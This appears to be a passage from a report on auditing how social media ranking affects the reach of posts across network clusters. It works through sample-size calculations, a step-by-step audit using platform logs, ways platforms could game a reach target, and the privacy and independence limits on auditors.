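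The 200 posts in one nurse's feed all depend on the same follows and habits, so they contain much less information than 200 posts from different people's feeds. For this reason, recording thousands of posts from each nurse would reduce the number of nurses needed only from 392 to about 376. If she treated every post as a separate observation, the usual formula for comparing two percentages would wrongly call for about 3,550 posts each month, or only 18 nurses.

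Following the same people helps much more.

| Design | Nurses needed |
|---|---|
| Different nurses each time, fall of 3 points | 392 per month |
| Same nurses both times, fall of 3 points | 118 |
| Different nurses each time, fall of 1 point | 3,528 per month |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a nurse's shares in January and June. If a third of the volunteers drop out, the auditor has to start with 177.

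These numbers are for one cluster. With 20 clusters and different people each time, detecting a fall of 3 points in each would take 15,680 volunteers, more than the 9,386 in the experiment by Stray and colleagues. Following the same people would take 2,360. Testing 20 clusters separately would also produce one false alarm on average if nothing had changed, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold and still more people. The standard deviation of 15 points is invented, and a real study would need a pilot to estimate it.

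A larger sample does not make volunteers typical. People who agree to install an extension may follow more varied accounts than those who refuse, and they browse on computers, while most people use their phones. Measuring change in the same volunteers' feeds over time reduces this problem, provided their feeds change in the same way as everyone else's.

### An audit with the platform's records

With the platform's logs, sampling error almost disappears for large clusters, and the auditor can measure individual posts. An audit could proceed as follows.

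1. Draw a cluster map from follows that predate the study, and leave a sealed copy with the regulator. Draw a second map from something the feed has influenced less, such as home region. Check that the results hold under other divisions of the same network.
2. For a random sample of visits, save every candidate post as well as the posts the user saw, and mark each as connected or unconnected.
3. Put the same candidates in two other orders, newest first and random. From the top of each list, take as many posts as the user actually saw.
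4. Calculate reach under all three orders, for connected and unconnected content separately. Compare posts at equal numbers of exposures, because small audiences look less spread out.
5. Beside reach, report the effective number of topics each user saw and the share of all posts that anyone saw.
6. Repeat the measurement every month, and before and after any major change to the ranking.

To illustrate the third step, suppose 500 posts are candidates for Ann's feed, and 200 of them are by authors outside her cluster. She sees 50 posts.

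| Order of the same 500 candidates | Posts from outside Ann's cluster | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's ranking | 10 | 4 |
| Newest first | 17 | 9 |
| Random | 20 on average | 10 |

In this invented example, the ranking shows Ann half as many posts from outside her cluster as a random order would, and cuts her range of topics by more than half. The random order is a baseline for comparison, not a suggested way to rank posts, because random suggestions score well on reach but interest almost nobody.

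All three orders use the same candidates, so comparing them cannot show whether the platform narrowed Ann's exposure when it selected those candidates. The auditor should also compare the connected candidates with all recent posts from the accounts Ann follows. For unconnected candidates, a fair comparison might be a random sample of recent posts in the languages she reads.

Repeating the audit helps identify why reach changes. If reach falls in the platform's ranking but holds steady in the other two orders, the ranking is the likely reason. If it falls in all three, the accounts people follow, the selection of candidates or the news itself has probably changed.

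Simulating a different order of posts does not show how people would respond to it. To measure that, the platform would have to give a small random group of users a chronological feed and keep another group on the usual one. Because ranking can also change whom people follow, as it did on X, the auditor should record whom each user in the test follows on the first day and use that list for the comparison.

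Researchers without access to a platform's logs could run a weaker version. On a platform that offers both feeds, volunteers' browser extensions could record the start of each, as Gauthier and colleagues did. This would show how the two feeds differ, but not whether the difference comes from selecting candidates or from ranking them.

### When the number becomes a target

If a regulator set a minimum for cross-cluster reach, companies would have a reason to raise the number in the easiest way, which might be to show everyone the same bland, popular posts. Suppose a platform has four equal clusters and its posts reach an average of 1.2 of them, weighted by exposures. If the platform then gives half of all exposures to one cat video, spread evenly over the four clusters, the average rises to 2.6, although every other post reaches as few clusters as before.

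The auditor can catch this by reporting the variety in each user's feed, the share of posts that anyone sees, and the number of clusters the median post reaches, which would still be about 1.2. But a flood warning that everyone needs would affect these numbers in the same way as the cat video, so someone has to look at which posts are spreading before deciding that the platform is cheating.

A platform could also put posts from other clusters so low in the feed that few people see them. If most people stop after 20 posts, placing ten such posts at the end of a batch of 50 costs the company very little. To address this, the audit could count an exposure only when at least half the post was on the screen for a second, and report reach separately for the top of the feed. This would not guarantee attention, because a video can play while nobody is watching. Requiring longer viewing would be stricter,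 but it would give more weight to posts that hold people's attention, including insults, and so bring back some of the faults of engagement as a measure.

Whoever draws the clusters can change the result without changing any feed. Suppose a town has 100 nurses and 100 farmers, and every post reaches only nurses or only farmers. If the clusters are based on job, each post reaches one cluster. If the platform instead divides the town by odd and even birthdays, each cluster contains about as many nurses as farmers, and each post reaches about two clusters. The platform can also raise the cross-cluster share by splitting the nurses into two equal clusters, so that half of the exposures between nurses count as crossings.

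An outside body should therefore draw the maps and fix them in advance. It could keep one map secret until the results are in, so that the platform cannot adjust its ranking to suit that map. But a company facing a fine under the Act has the right to examine the evidence, so the map would probably stay secret for only one dispute. Fixed maps also go out of date, and the company may know better than any outsider which groups matter on its platform.

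These safeguards assume that the records are accurate. An auditor could compare the platform's logs with feeds that volunteers recorded independently, and investigate any mismatch. This would catch widespread errors, but it could miss a platform that treats a few users differently. Solarova and colleagues also warn that auditors may depend financially on the companies they check. Rotating audit firms or using publicly funded auditors might reduce that risk.

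Privacy limits how much an auditor can collect and publish. A person's exposure history or cluster can suggest an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation. Browser extensions also record posts by volunteers' friends, who have not agreed to take part. An auditor can work in a secure environment, replace names with codes and publish only totals for large clusters. But if the auditor leaves out clusters of fewer than 1,000 people, the published results will omit a network of 600 gay teenagers and won't show whether the rest of the platform has stopped seeing their posts.

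Secure environments also make errors harder to find, because other scientists cannot check the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect this to be a problem for peer review under Article 40. A regulator could approve a second team to repeat the calculation on the same records, though that team would have to pass the same tests as the first.
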